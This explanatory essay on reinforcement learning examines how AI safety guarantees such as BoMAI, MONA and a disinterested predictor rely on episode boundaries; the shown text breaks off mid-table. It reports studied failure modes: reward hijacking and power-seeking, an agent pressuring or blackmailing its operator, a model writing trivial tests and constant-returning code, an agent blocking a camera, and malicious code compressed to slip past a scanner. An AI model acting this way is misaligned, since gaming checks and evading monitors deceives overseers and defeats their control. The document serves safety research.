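# AI safety guarantees in tasks that never end: which hold, which fail and which need restating

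## Episodes, endless tasks and average reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action. The environment then produces a reward, which is a number, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. Training is a search for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

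The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state and reward for every state-action pair. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

Some tasks are divided into bounded runs called episodes. After each episode, the world returns to a starting state, and later rewards no longer count towards that episode. A continuing task has no final step and no reset. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives chess as the standard episodic task, since a bad move in one game does not affect the next, and a Mars rover as an example of a continuing task. If the rover hits a rock and damages a sensor, it has to work with that damage on every later trip.

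Much of the theory of safe reinforcement learning assumes that tasks are divided into episodes, including results about agents that do not plan far ahead, accept interruption by a human, or keep harm below a set limit. An agent that runs for months, keeps notes from one job to the next, or goes on learning while in use breaks at least one assumption behind those results. Whether a result still holds for such an agent depends partly on how one adds up the reward and partly on what happens to the world and the agent's memory when a run stops.

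### Three ways to score a policy

The simplest score is the total reward over a fixed number of steps, the horizon H:

V(π, H) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H]

Here π is the policy, R₁ is the reward on the first step, and E is the expected value, an average over the chance events in the environment and the policy. The expected sum of rewards is the natural score for an episode, but in an endless task it can grow without bound, and two policies with infinite scores are hard to compare.

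The common remedy is discounting. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

V(π, γ) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

The discounted sum stays finite when γ is below 1. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) follow the usual practice of scoring episodic tasks by the plain total and continuing tasks by the discounted sum. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, the agent has no reason to walk to a reward it cannot reach immediately.

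A reward of 1 on every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, those after step 100 carry about 37% of the total weight, so the phrase "an agent with a horizon of 100 steps" describes a discounted agent only loosely, although it is exact for an agent with H = 100.

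Discounting is mathematically equivalent to having episodes of random length. Suppose that at every step the world returns to its start with probability 1−γ, and that rewards are not discounted. Each run between resets then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this construction in a proof, where the expected undiscounted total of a run equals the discounted sum in the original problem, and the average reward per step equals (1−γ) times that sum.

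The remaining score gives every step the same weight, however late it comes. It is the average reward, the long-run reward per step:

ρ(π) = lim (1/T) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T], as T grows without bound

With finitely many states, the limit exists for any policy that does not change over time. Since ρ describes only the long run, theorists pair it with the differential value of a state, which is how much more total reward the state leads to than the long-run average would give:

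v(s) = E[(R₁ − ρ) + (R₂ − ρ) + (R₃ − ρ) + … | start in s]

If the policy makes the world cycle with a fixed period, this sum can oscillate for ever, so one takes the average of its partial sums instead. Naik describes ρ and v as the long-term and short-term parts of the same stream of rewards. The differential values average to zero if one weights each state by the share of time the policy spends there.

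### A worked example

An example world has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where on each step it can stay and receive a reward of 1, or move to B and receive a reward of 0. In B it receives a reward of 3 on every step and can never leave.

| Score | Always stay | Move at once | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, H = 1 | 1 | 0 | stay |
| Total, H = 2 | 2 | 3 | move |
| Total, H = 10 | 10 | 27 | move |
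| Discounted, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 | stay |
| Discounted, γ = 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 27 | move |
| Average reward | 1 | 3 | move |

Over H steps, staying earns H and moving earns 3(H−1), so moving earns more when H is at least 2. With discounting, staying earns 1/(1−γ) and moving earns 3γ/(1−γ), so moving earns more when γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 1/3 the effective horizon is 1.5 steps, which is also the value of H at which the two choices would earn the same. The two horizons do not match like this in general.

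The average rewards are 1 and 3. The first step, which gives no reward, has no effect on ρ because its share of the T steps goes to zero as T grows. It does affect the differential values. For the policy that moves, v(B) is 0 and v(A) is −3, because starting in A gives 3 less total reward than starting in B.

Suppose an agent stays in A for a million steps and then moves to B. It earns 1 per step while it waits instead of the 3 it would earn in B, so it loses 2 million in total reward. Its long-run average is still 3. Average reward by itself doesn't penalize any finite loss, however large. This is harmless when the loss is a delay in a warehouse, but much more worrying when the loss is an accident.

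### When the average depends on the starting state

A policy's average reward can depend on where the agent starts. In the A/B world, the policy that stays in A has an average of 1 if the agent starts in A and 3 if it starts in B. The best achievable average is 3 from both states, but only because B has the higher reward. If B's reward were 0.5 instead, the best average would be 1 from A and 0.5 from B, and the environment would have no single "optimal average reward".

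Theorists usually exclude such cases by assumption. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) give the standard definitions in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. An environment is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy can get the agent from one to the other. It is weakly communicating if it has exactly one closed set of states that communicate, and the agent visits every state outside that set only finitely often, whatever its policy. In both kinds of environment, the best average reward is the same from every starting state. The A/B world is neither communicating, because no policy leads from B back to A, nor weakly communicating, because an agent can stay in A for ever.

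*On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) repeats an observation by Bartlett and Tewari that weakly communicating environments are the most general class in which an algorithm can be sure of finding a policy with the best average from a single stream of experience. The A/B world shows why. An agent that starts in A and has never seen B cannot tell whether the reward in B is 3 or 0.5. It can find out only by going there, and it cannot come back. Going is wrong if the reward is 0.5 and staying is wrong if it is 3, so no algorithm can be sure of succeeding. Researchers call a low-reward B a trap. Recent theory still relies on weak communication, including the guarantees in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

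Some authors treat the gap as a technicality. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every policy settles into one long-run pattern, wherever it starts. It adds that any problem can be made to fit this assumption by giving every possible transition a tiny extra probability ε, which changes each policy's score by an amount on the order of ε. In the A/B world, the change is much larger. With a tiny chance of slipping from A to B and the same chance of slipping back, an agent that tries to stay in A spends half its time in each state in the long run, so its average jumps from 1 to 2 no matter how small ε is. At least when the score is a long-run average, an environment with states that the agent cannot leave is a different problem from one with states that are merely very hard to leave.

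### The case against discounting

Most practical algorithms for continuing tasks use a discount factor. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting does not define a proper optimisation problem in continuing tasks when the agent uses function approximation. An agent using function approximation computes its actions from a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The alternative, a table with a separate entry for each state, is impractical in any large environment.

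An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and one number for each candidate. Discounting gives each policy a separate number for each state. Under the textbook definition, a policy is therefore optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. With a table, such a policy always exists. With function approximation, the agent can represent only some policies, possibly none of which is best in every state.

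For example, a world might alternate between states X and Y whatever the agent does, with sensor readings that are the same in both, so the agent must follow the same policy in both. In X, going left gives a reward of 2 and going right gives 0. In Y, left gives 0 and right gives 1. At γ = 1/4, the policy "always left" has a value of about 2.13 in X and 0.53 in Y, while "always right" has a value of about 0.27 in X and 1.07 in Y, so neither is better in both states. Choosing at random doesn't help, because raising the probability of going left always raises the value in X and lowers it in Y. The discounted criterion therefore ranks none of these policies above another. Average reward does rank them, since "always left" averages 1 per step, "always right" averages 0.5, and mixtures fall in between.

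One could boil the values down to a single number by giving each state a weight. Naik and colleagues go through the candidates. Weights based on the starting state favour the first stretch of the agent's life, and in a continuing task the agent may never see its starting state again. It seems more sensible to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. But then the discount factor drops out:

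Σ d(s) V(s) = ρ/(1−γ)

Here d(s) is the policy's long-run share of time in state s, and V(s) is its discounted value from that state. If the first state comes from d, every later state follows the same distribution, so the expected reward on every step is ρ and the discounted sum is ρ/(1−γ). For any fixed γ, the policy with the highest score under this rule is therefore the one with the highest average reward.

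The A/B world confirms this, though the result looks odd. The policy that moves spends its long run in B, so its weighted score at γ = 0 is 3, while the policy that stays scores 1. The table above ranks staying higher at γ = 0. Both results are correct, because the table scores the policies from A and the weighted rule scores them from the states they end up in. An ordinary learning algorithm with γ = 0 would stay, because it picks the action with the higher discounted value in the current state. When used in such an algorithm, γ changes which behaviour training produces, and Naik and colleagues conclude that it belongs to the solution method, not the definition of the task.

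In any finite environment, there is a critical value of γ above which the discounted optimum also maximises the average reward, but nobody knows that value before knowing the environment. In the A/B world it is 1/3. In an example from the same paper, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 on the fifth step, and discounting favours the larger reward only when γ is above about 0.84. Learning also tends to become unstable as γ nears 1, and experiments support this. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) found that all the standard algorithms they tested did badly on continuing tasks with large discount factors. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward helped a great deal, though performance on the larger tasks still declined as γ rose.

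The title of the 2019 paper claims somewhat more than its argument supports. Discounted value from a fixed starting distribution is a good objective because it gives each policy one number, and Pan and colleagues define the value of a continuing task this way. The objection that it measures the wrong part of a long life is a judgement about what matters, and that judgement may be different for a system that is most dangerous in its first week. The point about function approximation is harder to answer, because a theorem about the policy that is optimal in every state need not apply to a neural network that cannot represent that policy.

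Average reward has drawbacks too, because it needs the assumptions about communication and can be slow to measure. Riemer and colleagues show that as environments grow, the time a policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern grows as a power of the number of states. Designers who cannot wait that long update the agent early, which reintroduces a bias towards the short term. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress on average reward, with many fundamental statistical questions still open.

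### Three jobs of an episode

In a textbook episodic task, the end of a run does three jobs at once:

- It limits which rewards count towards the run (the reward cut-off).
- It puts the world back into a starting state (the world reset).
- It separates one run's learning and memory from the next (the memory break).

These come apart easily, and a safety result may need only one of them.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the reward cut-off with an agent that can either wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1 into a state it can never leave, where every later step gives a reward of −1. If the run has a fixed length and the agent's input includes the time left, its best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the losses all fall after the cut-off. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot trained to cover as much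 ground as possible in a fixed time, similarly learned to throw itself forward at the end of the run, in what the researchers call a "photo finish", and would have ended up lying on the floor if the simulation had continued.

The same researchers also kept the resets but stopped treating them as the end of the task. They stopped each training run after 200 steps to give the robot varied experience, but added the estimated value of the last state to the reward so far, as if the run had continued. Although the resets were of the same kind as before, Hopper behaved in the opposite way at the boundary and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

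Wan and colleagues also use the term "continuing task" for cases like this, because rewards after the reset still matter. They trained simulated walking robots in a version with no time limit, in which a fall subtracted 10 from the reward and triggered a reset, and all later rewards counted. In that version, these agents outscored agents that the same algorithms had trained on the episodic task, and they did so by accepting more falls in exchange for more reward. A fall is almost always worth avoiding when it ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, but an agent that can continue after losing 10 may earn more overall by risking it.

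Removing world resets altogether makes learning much harder. The same study ran four algorithms on five simulated robots with no resets, then repeated the runs with a small chance of a random reset at each step. With resets, the algorithm SAC's gain over random behaviour was 1,384% higher on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, and 201% higher on a humanoid that has to stand up. On Pusher, a robot arm, resets made almost no difference. These figures use the best of three reset rates, which slightly overstates the benefit of resets, but hardly enough to explain gaps of that size.

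The researchers found two causes. The humanoid got stuck in a small region of poor states, and resets moved it out. One of Swimmer's angles could grow without limit, so the agent kept getting readings it had never seen before. When the researchers wrapped the angle to a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved by between 347% and 1,608% without resets. All five robots were in weakly communicating environments, and the researchers had to widen the range of the Ant robot's legs so that it could get up after flipping over. They left Hopper out of this test because it cannot stand up after a fall.

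If episodes have a finite average length and all begin in the same way, resetting the world also gives every policy exactly one long-run distribution over states, a property that the theory of continuing tasks has to assume. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) proves this by treating episodic training as one endless process in which the end of each episode leads to the start of the next. The proof relies on the fact that the agent can get from any state it ever reaches to any other through a restart. For example, adding a restart to the A/B world lets an agent in B get back to A.

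Huang's loop is also relevant to the memory break, because the learning continues after the decision task ends. In ordinary episodic training, the network's parameters carry over from run to run so that the agent can improve, and the break covers only what the agent holds in memory during a run. A deployed system with frozen parameters and an empty memory at every start has a complete break. If that system is given a file of notes that survives from one job to the next, the break is gone, even if each job still has its own reward and deadline.

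A task can also end without a reset, so the agent never gets another run. Naik, Abbas and colleagues (2021) call this a "single-life" problem in *Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting*.

### Continuing tasks and continual learning

The same presentation warns against confusing continuing tasks with continual learning. In a continuing task the interaction has no final step, whereas in continual learning the agent never stops learning, usually because the world keeps changing. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Some researchers go further and would give up the optimal policy as the goal.

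Continuing tasks and continual learning can occur separately. A controller with a fixed policy that regulates a data centre's temperature for years faces a continuing task but learns nothing. A program that learns from each of a changing series of games is a continual learner, though all its tasks come in episodes. Much of the work that Pan and colleagues survey is of this second kind, where tasks arrive one after another and the agent is always at risk of forgetting old ones as it learns new ones. Researchers use the terms loosely. Huang writes "continual" for what most others call "continuing", and Riemer and colleagues model continual learning as a single large continuing environment in which each task is a region.

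Continuing tasks and continual learning raise different problems for a safety guarantee. An evaluator can examine a fixed policy before it is deployed on a continuing task, but the examination may not cover a long enough period. A continual learner can change its policy after deployment, so by its sixth month it may be running one that did not exist when the evaluator looked.

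## The case for keeping episodes: agents rewarded only within one

The main argument for episodes as a safety device is that an agent rewarded only until the end of an episode gains nothing from power it could use only afterwards. This addresses the worry that a capable agent maximising reward over a long future might do best by seizing control of whatever produces its reward and stopping anyone who could interfere. Researchers call this reward hijacking, and it is one case of instrumental convergence, the broader prediction that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power because it helps them achieve that goal.

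### Boxed Myopic AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) built this argument into a complete design, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI is theoretical. Nobody could run it, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door and a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has m steps. If the operator presses the door button after j steps, the computer fills in the remaining m−j steps with empty replies and rewards of 0 before the door opens. The door locks again when the operator starts the next episode. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

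At step j of episode i, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected reward for the rest of that episode:

V = E[r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1)]

Suppose the agent has worked out how to take over the world. Nothing leaves the room except the operator, so the plan has to go through the operator, who can't act outside until the door opens. By then the agent has already received every reward counted in V, so the plan can't raise V.

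Cohen and colleagues express this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the agent's decisions, its rewards and other parts of the world. An arrow connects one node to another if the first directly affects the second. An agent has a control incentive over a node if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that node, to a reward it is maximising. In BoMAI's diagram, arrows run from the agent's actions to the outside world, and from there to the rewards of later episodes, but never to a reward in the current episode. The agent therefore has no control incentive over the outside world.

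BoMAI needs only one of an episode's three jobs, the reward cut-off, which the locked door enforces. The world doesn't reset when the operator goes home between episodes, and the agent remembers all its earlier ones. A BoMAI could therefore work for years, as long as its work was divided into episodes.

Some bad incentives remain inside the room. If the operator leaves early, the agent loses the remaining rewards, so it has a reason to keep the operator there. It also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about blackmail, where the agent threatens damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They argue that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defuse any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This asks a lot of the operator, who still has to go home and carry on with ordinary life.

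### What the proof assumes

The diagram shows how the world works, but the agent acts on what it believes. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rewards are "set in silicon", since they are stored in computer memory that someone could later alter. The agent might come to believe that its reward is the stored number rather than the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well.

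The proposed remedy is to bias the agent's starting beliefs. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts replies and rewards. The program has ℓ cells of memory it can use during an episode, and unlimited memory it can use only between episodes. A hypothesis's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. At β = 0.1, ten extra cells cut its weight by a factor of ten billion. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, revised the penalty to count a program's internal states as well, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding a cell.

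The safety theorem concerns "benign" hypotheses, in which current rewards do not depend on what current actions cause outside. From some episode onwards, the agent's leading hypothesis is always benign, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

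The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten standard test environments and found the smallest neural network that scored above the median in each. The networks had layers of 8 to 20 units for environments with two or three dimensions, and 400 to 1,600 units for those with 24. This suggests that larger environments need larger models, which is a much looser claim than the one in the proof, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The theorem also does not specify the episode after which the agent is safe. For earlier episodes, they offer only an informal argument that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

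BoMAI also has to learn without dangerous trial and error. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions, and the agent learns from watching. The probability p of handing over an episode is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that this exploration fades:

E[p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …] < ∞

The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If an exploratory episode would teach it an expected amount G, the agent explores with a probability p proportional to G, so its expected gain is at least proportional to G², or equivalently to p². These expected gains can't add up to more than the initial uncertainty. In the limit, the agent also earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

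The probability p of calling the mentor can approach zero without the calls ever ending. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities themselves would add up to infinity, so the agent would keep calling the mentor for ever, at longer and longer intervals. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once the agent does well enough, which gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

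### Removing the boundary

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work. It could instead spend ten steps, unrewarded, persuading the operator to set up something outside the sealed room that would fix its reward at 1 per step. This works with probability q, and if it fails, the agent goes back to earning 0.6 per step. With the episode cut-off, the agent would lose 6 in reward by trying and could never make it up.

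Now suppose rewards keep arriving after the door opens. Honest work yields 0.6m over the episode and the attempt yields (m−10)(0.6 + 0.4q) on average, so the attempt yields more on average when q is above 15/(m−10).

| Length of episode | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 25 steps or fewer | never pays |
| 100 steps | above 17% |
| 1,000 steps | above 1.5% |
| No end, average reward | any chance above zero |

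The argument fails at the claim that all the rewards have arrived before anything outside can change. Without a room, a short deadline protects only against plans that take too long to produce reward. Average reward removes even that protection, because it ignores any finite loss. Discounting gives partial protection. At γ = 0.99, the attempt increases the agent's expected return when q is above about 16%.

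If m grows without limit but opening the door still ends all reward, outside power remains useless to the agent. But the agent loses more reward when the operator leaves a longer episode, so it has a stronger reason to prevent that. The theorems also stop applying, because they describe what happens as the number of completed episodes grows. The agent picks its leading hypothesis and decides whether to explore only at the start of an episode, so in an endless one it would do each just once.

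### MONA: crediting one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, moves the reward cut-off from the end of the episode to the end of each step, and does not use the room. It aims to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It addresses only multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps together.

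Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the (possibly discounted) rewards that follow. MONA picks the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action and r_I is the immediate reward. The other term, r_A, is approval: an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Approval works as a kind of reward shaping, and all the agent's training in foresight comes from it. The overseer must base it on what they expect to happen, not on what they see happen.

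The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, is about control incentives. With ordinary training, an agent taking an action at step i has a control incentive over every later state and reward up to the last step, T. With MONA, it has one only over the state that the action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces paths through the diagram. In ordinary training there is a chain

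aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

for every later step j, and it ends at a reward that counts towards action aᵢ. With MONA the same arrows exist, because actions still have consequences, but rⱼ no longer counts towards aᵢ. Nothing after step i lies on a path to a reward that does count.

The theorem does not rule out an incentive for the agent to manipulate the overseer into giving approval, and Farquhar and colleagues say that this incentive remains. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a trained network can act far-sightedly for other reasons.

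### Two experiments

In the test-writing experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, tried to solve short Python problems by first writing ten test cases and then a program. A separate model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

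The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same scores, but MONA credited the tests only with their own score, while ordinary training also credited them with the program's later score. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction subtly affected what the model explored.

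After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Returning A instead of sorted(A) also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to its reward. Later in training, its programs returned constants. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on independent tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward, did better on the independent tests, and answered the sorting problem with sorted(A).

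MONA did not reward the model for writing varied tests, since ten copies of a correct test score as well as ten different ones. The model presumably wrote varied tests because it already tended to before MONA training. MONA removed the incentive to cheat and left the model's existing habits unchanged, which helps only if those habits are good.

The camera experiment allowed longer plans, with episodes of up to 50 steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid pushes boxes into a hole, earning 1 for each box and losing 0.01 on every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the agent should push in one box and stop. But it can also block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. The step penalties add up to at most 0.5, so a second box always earns more than the extra steps lose. Blocking the camera keeps the episode from ending, which shows that an episode boundary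 offers little protection when the agent can delay it.

The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. They took the approval from a policy that behaves as intended, and added noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. Without approval, an agent with a short horizon could not do the task. However, very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval did.

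A neural network version showed the same contrast when averaged over ten trials per method. The researchers also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack. In a harder version, where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe, but developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

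In a third experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training again produced a two-step hack and MONA did not. Another experiment, on auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion between bidders that the researchers had expected.

### Does MONA need an episode?

The proof of Theorem 3.1 does not depend on a finite horizon. T only labels the last step, and wherever one cuts off the diagram, the later nodes have no path to a reward that counts. Crediting each action with its own reward works equally well in an endless stream. In the A/B world, an agent with γ = 0 stays in A for its reward of 1. An overseer who knows that B gives a reward of 3 per step can get the agent to move by giving the move an approval of 2, but the agent would also move if the overseer were wrong and B were a trap.

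Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best policy for the measured reward if approval equals the expected future reward under that policy. In an endless task, differential values can replace the expected future reward. In the A/B world, staying then scores 1 − 3 = −2 and moving scores 0 + 0 = 0, so the agent moves. The proof also shows that MONA would learn every profitable hack if approval perfectly predicted measured reward, so its safety depends on the overseer not foreseeing the hack or not approving of it.

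The harder requirement to meet in a long deployment is that approval must not depend on observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when it does. In their loan experiment, a model summarised an application and then decided on it from the summary alone, and was meant to ignore nationality. The researchers had a frozen model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. Although the training was still myopic, the model being trained soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model's decisions.

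Six months into a deployment, an overseer has seen how the early actions turned out. This knowledge poses no risk unless the overseer uses it to revise later approvals, because the early actions have already received their credit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward expected under some expert's policy, MONA earns at least as much as the expert. If the overseer then measures how well the improved policy does, bases the next round of approvals on that, and keeps repeating the process, the result is policy iteration, a standard algorithm. In a finite environment with discounting, it arrives at the best long-run policy for the measured reward, even if that policy relies on hacks. An overseer can refuse to approve a hack they recognise, but will approve more hacking if they see only that results have improved.

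Developers can slow this drift by recording every approval before anyone sees the outcome and by keeping the approval rule fixed. Both are possible without episodes, but a fixed rule becomes outdated as the world changes. Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. It is slightly less safe to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, as their main experiments did. A prediction market could predict further ahead, but its traders might spot a hidden hack and bid up the action because it will earn high reward. In the method that depends most on outcomes, overseers wait for the real outcome before giving approval, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

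A compromise is to credit each action with rewards over the next M steps, plus approval for where it ends up. Without episodes, this window moves forward at every step. An action at step 10 may get credit for a reward at step 12. That reward depends on what the agent does at step 11, which depends on rewards after step 12. Rewards outside the window therefore still influence the action indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be hard to predict but milder than in ordinary training. In an episode, every window stops at the same final step, so rewards after that step have no such influence.

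Shorter windows aren't always safer. An agent that looks M steps ahead can find a longer hack by accident if the preparations happen to be rewarded within M steps. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which looking one step ahead earns a total of 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91. They therefore don't claim to prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks, and argue only that an agent is much less likely to find one by accident than by searching for it.

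### A predictor with no stake in what happens next

A more recent proposal keeps the consequences of deployment out of training altogether. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. Training can penalise the predictor for inaccurate estimates, including estimates of what its own answers would cause. It must not reward, penalise or select a predictor for what its answers actually cause, or for what anyone would like them to cause.

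The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if deploying it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds answers it predicts to be harmful. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of training loss, among randomly initialised predictors with about that loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, and that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors.

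Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that would have to get 100 harmful messages past the guardrail for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A single bias, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000. The bound follows from simple algebra, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown R to be small in any specific scenario.

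In the formal version of the training rule, swapping possible futures that the predictor's starting assumptions treat as equivalent should not change how training behaves. In one example, a number moves up or down at random, and the predictor's forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. An imperfect predictor may break the symmetry through lopsided errors, so the requirement applies only to the training process.

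In this design, the training run takes the place of the episode. Developers may add observed outcomes to a larger dataset for a later run, but never feed them back into the current one. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries. The design therefore has a strict reward cut-off and a complete memory break, but it does not reset the world. A system that learns throughout deployment has no gap between runs. Bengio and colleagues warn that selecting predictors by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, since a predictor can reduce its error by making its predictions come true.

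The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable effect, so Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the whole deployment stays within the risk limit. If the risks of single answers add up in a known way, developers of a deployment with a fixed end could divide the limit among its answers, for example by giving each of 1,000 answers a thousandth of it. In a deployment that never ends, each answer's equal share would be zero. Bengio and colleagues leave other schemes, including resets after each episode, to future work.

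### What short horizons cost

MONA gives up some performance almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably never have learned it. Missing such a move is a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is a rough stand-in for what people want, a baffling move that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which.

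In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA and recommended improving monitoring first. They also expected monitoring to fail eventually if developers train against it. In their example, an agent sends out malicious code to make money, but a scanner catches it. Ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code earns no reward unless the overseer sees merit in it.

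MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the test-writing task, the model could still have written a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it. That may be a severe restriction for a very capable agent.

There is also a case for letting overseers see outcomes. Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, which is a single-step hack. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed countering this by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an answer. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on overseers' foresight and to counter single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging answers. The choice depends on whether an answer or its apparent results are more likely to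 fool overseers.

A short horizon also removes useful incentives to plan for the future. BoMAI has no incentive to leave useful notes for its next episode, and a Mars rover trained only on each step's reward has no incentive to protect its sensors unless an overseer has thought to reward it for doing so.

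## The case for abandoning episodes: learning throughout deployment

Researchers who study continual learning worry less about far-sighted agents than about agents that stop learning after training. Developers train these agents in episodes and then release them into a world that keeps changing. The researchers propose removing the memory break between episodes and letting the agent learn for as long as it runs.

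### Four foundations and their replacements

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject four foundations of ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Usual foundation | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process, usually with states the agent can revisit | The real world never returns to an earlier state | History process |
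| Finding an optimal policy | Learning could stop once the agent had found it | Behaviour in response to experience |
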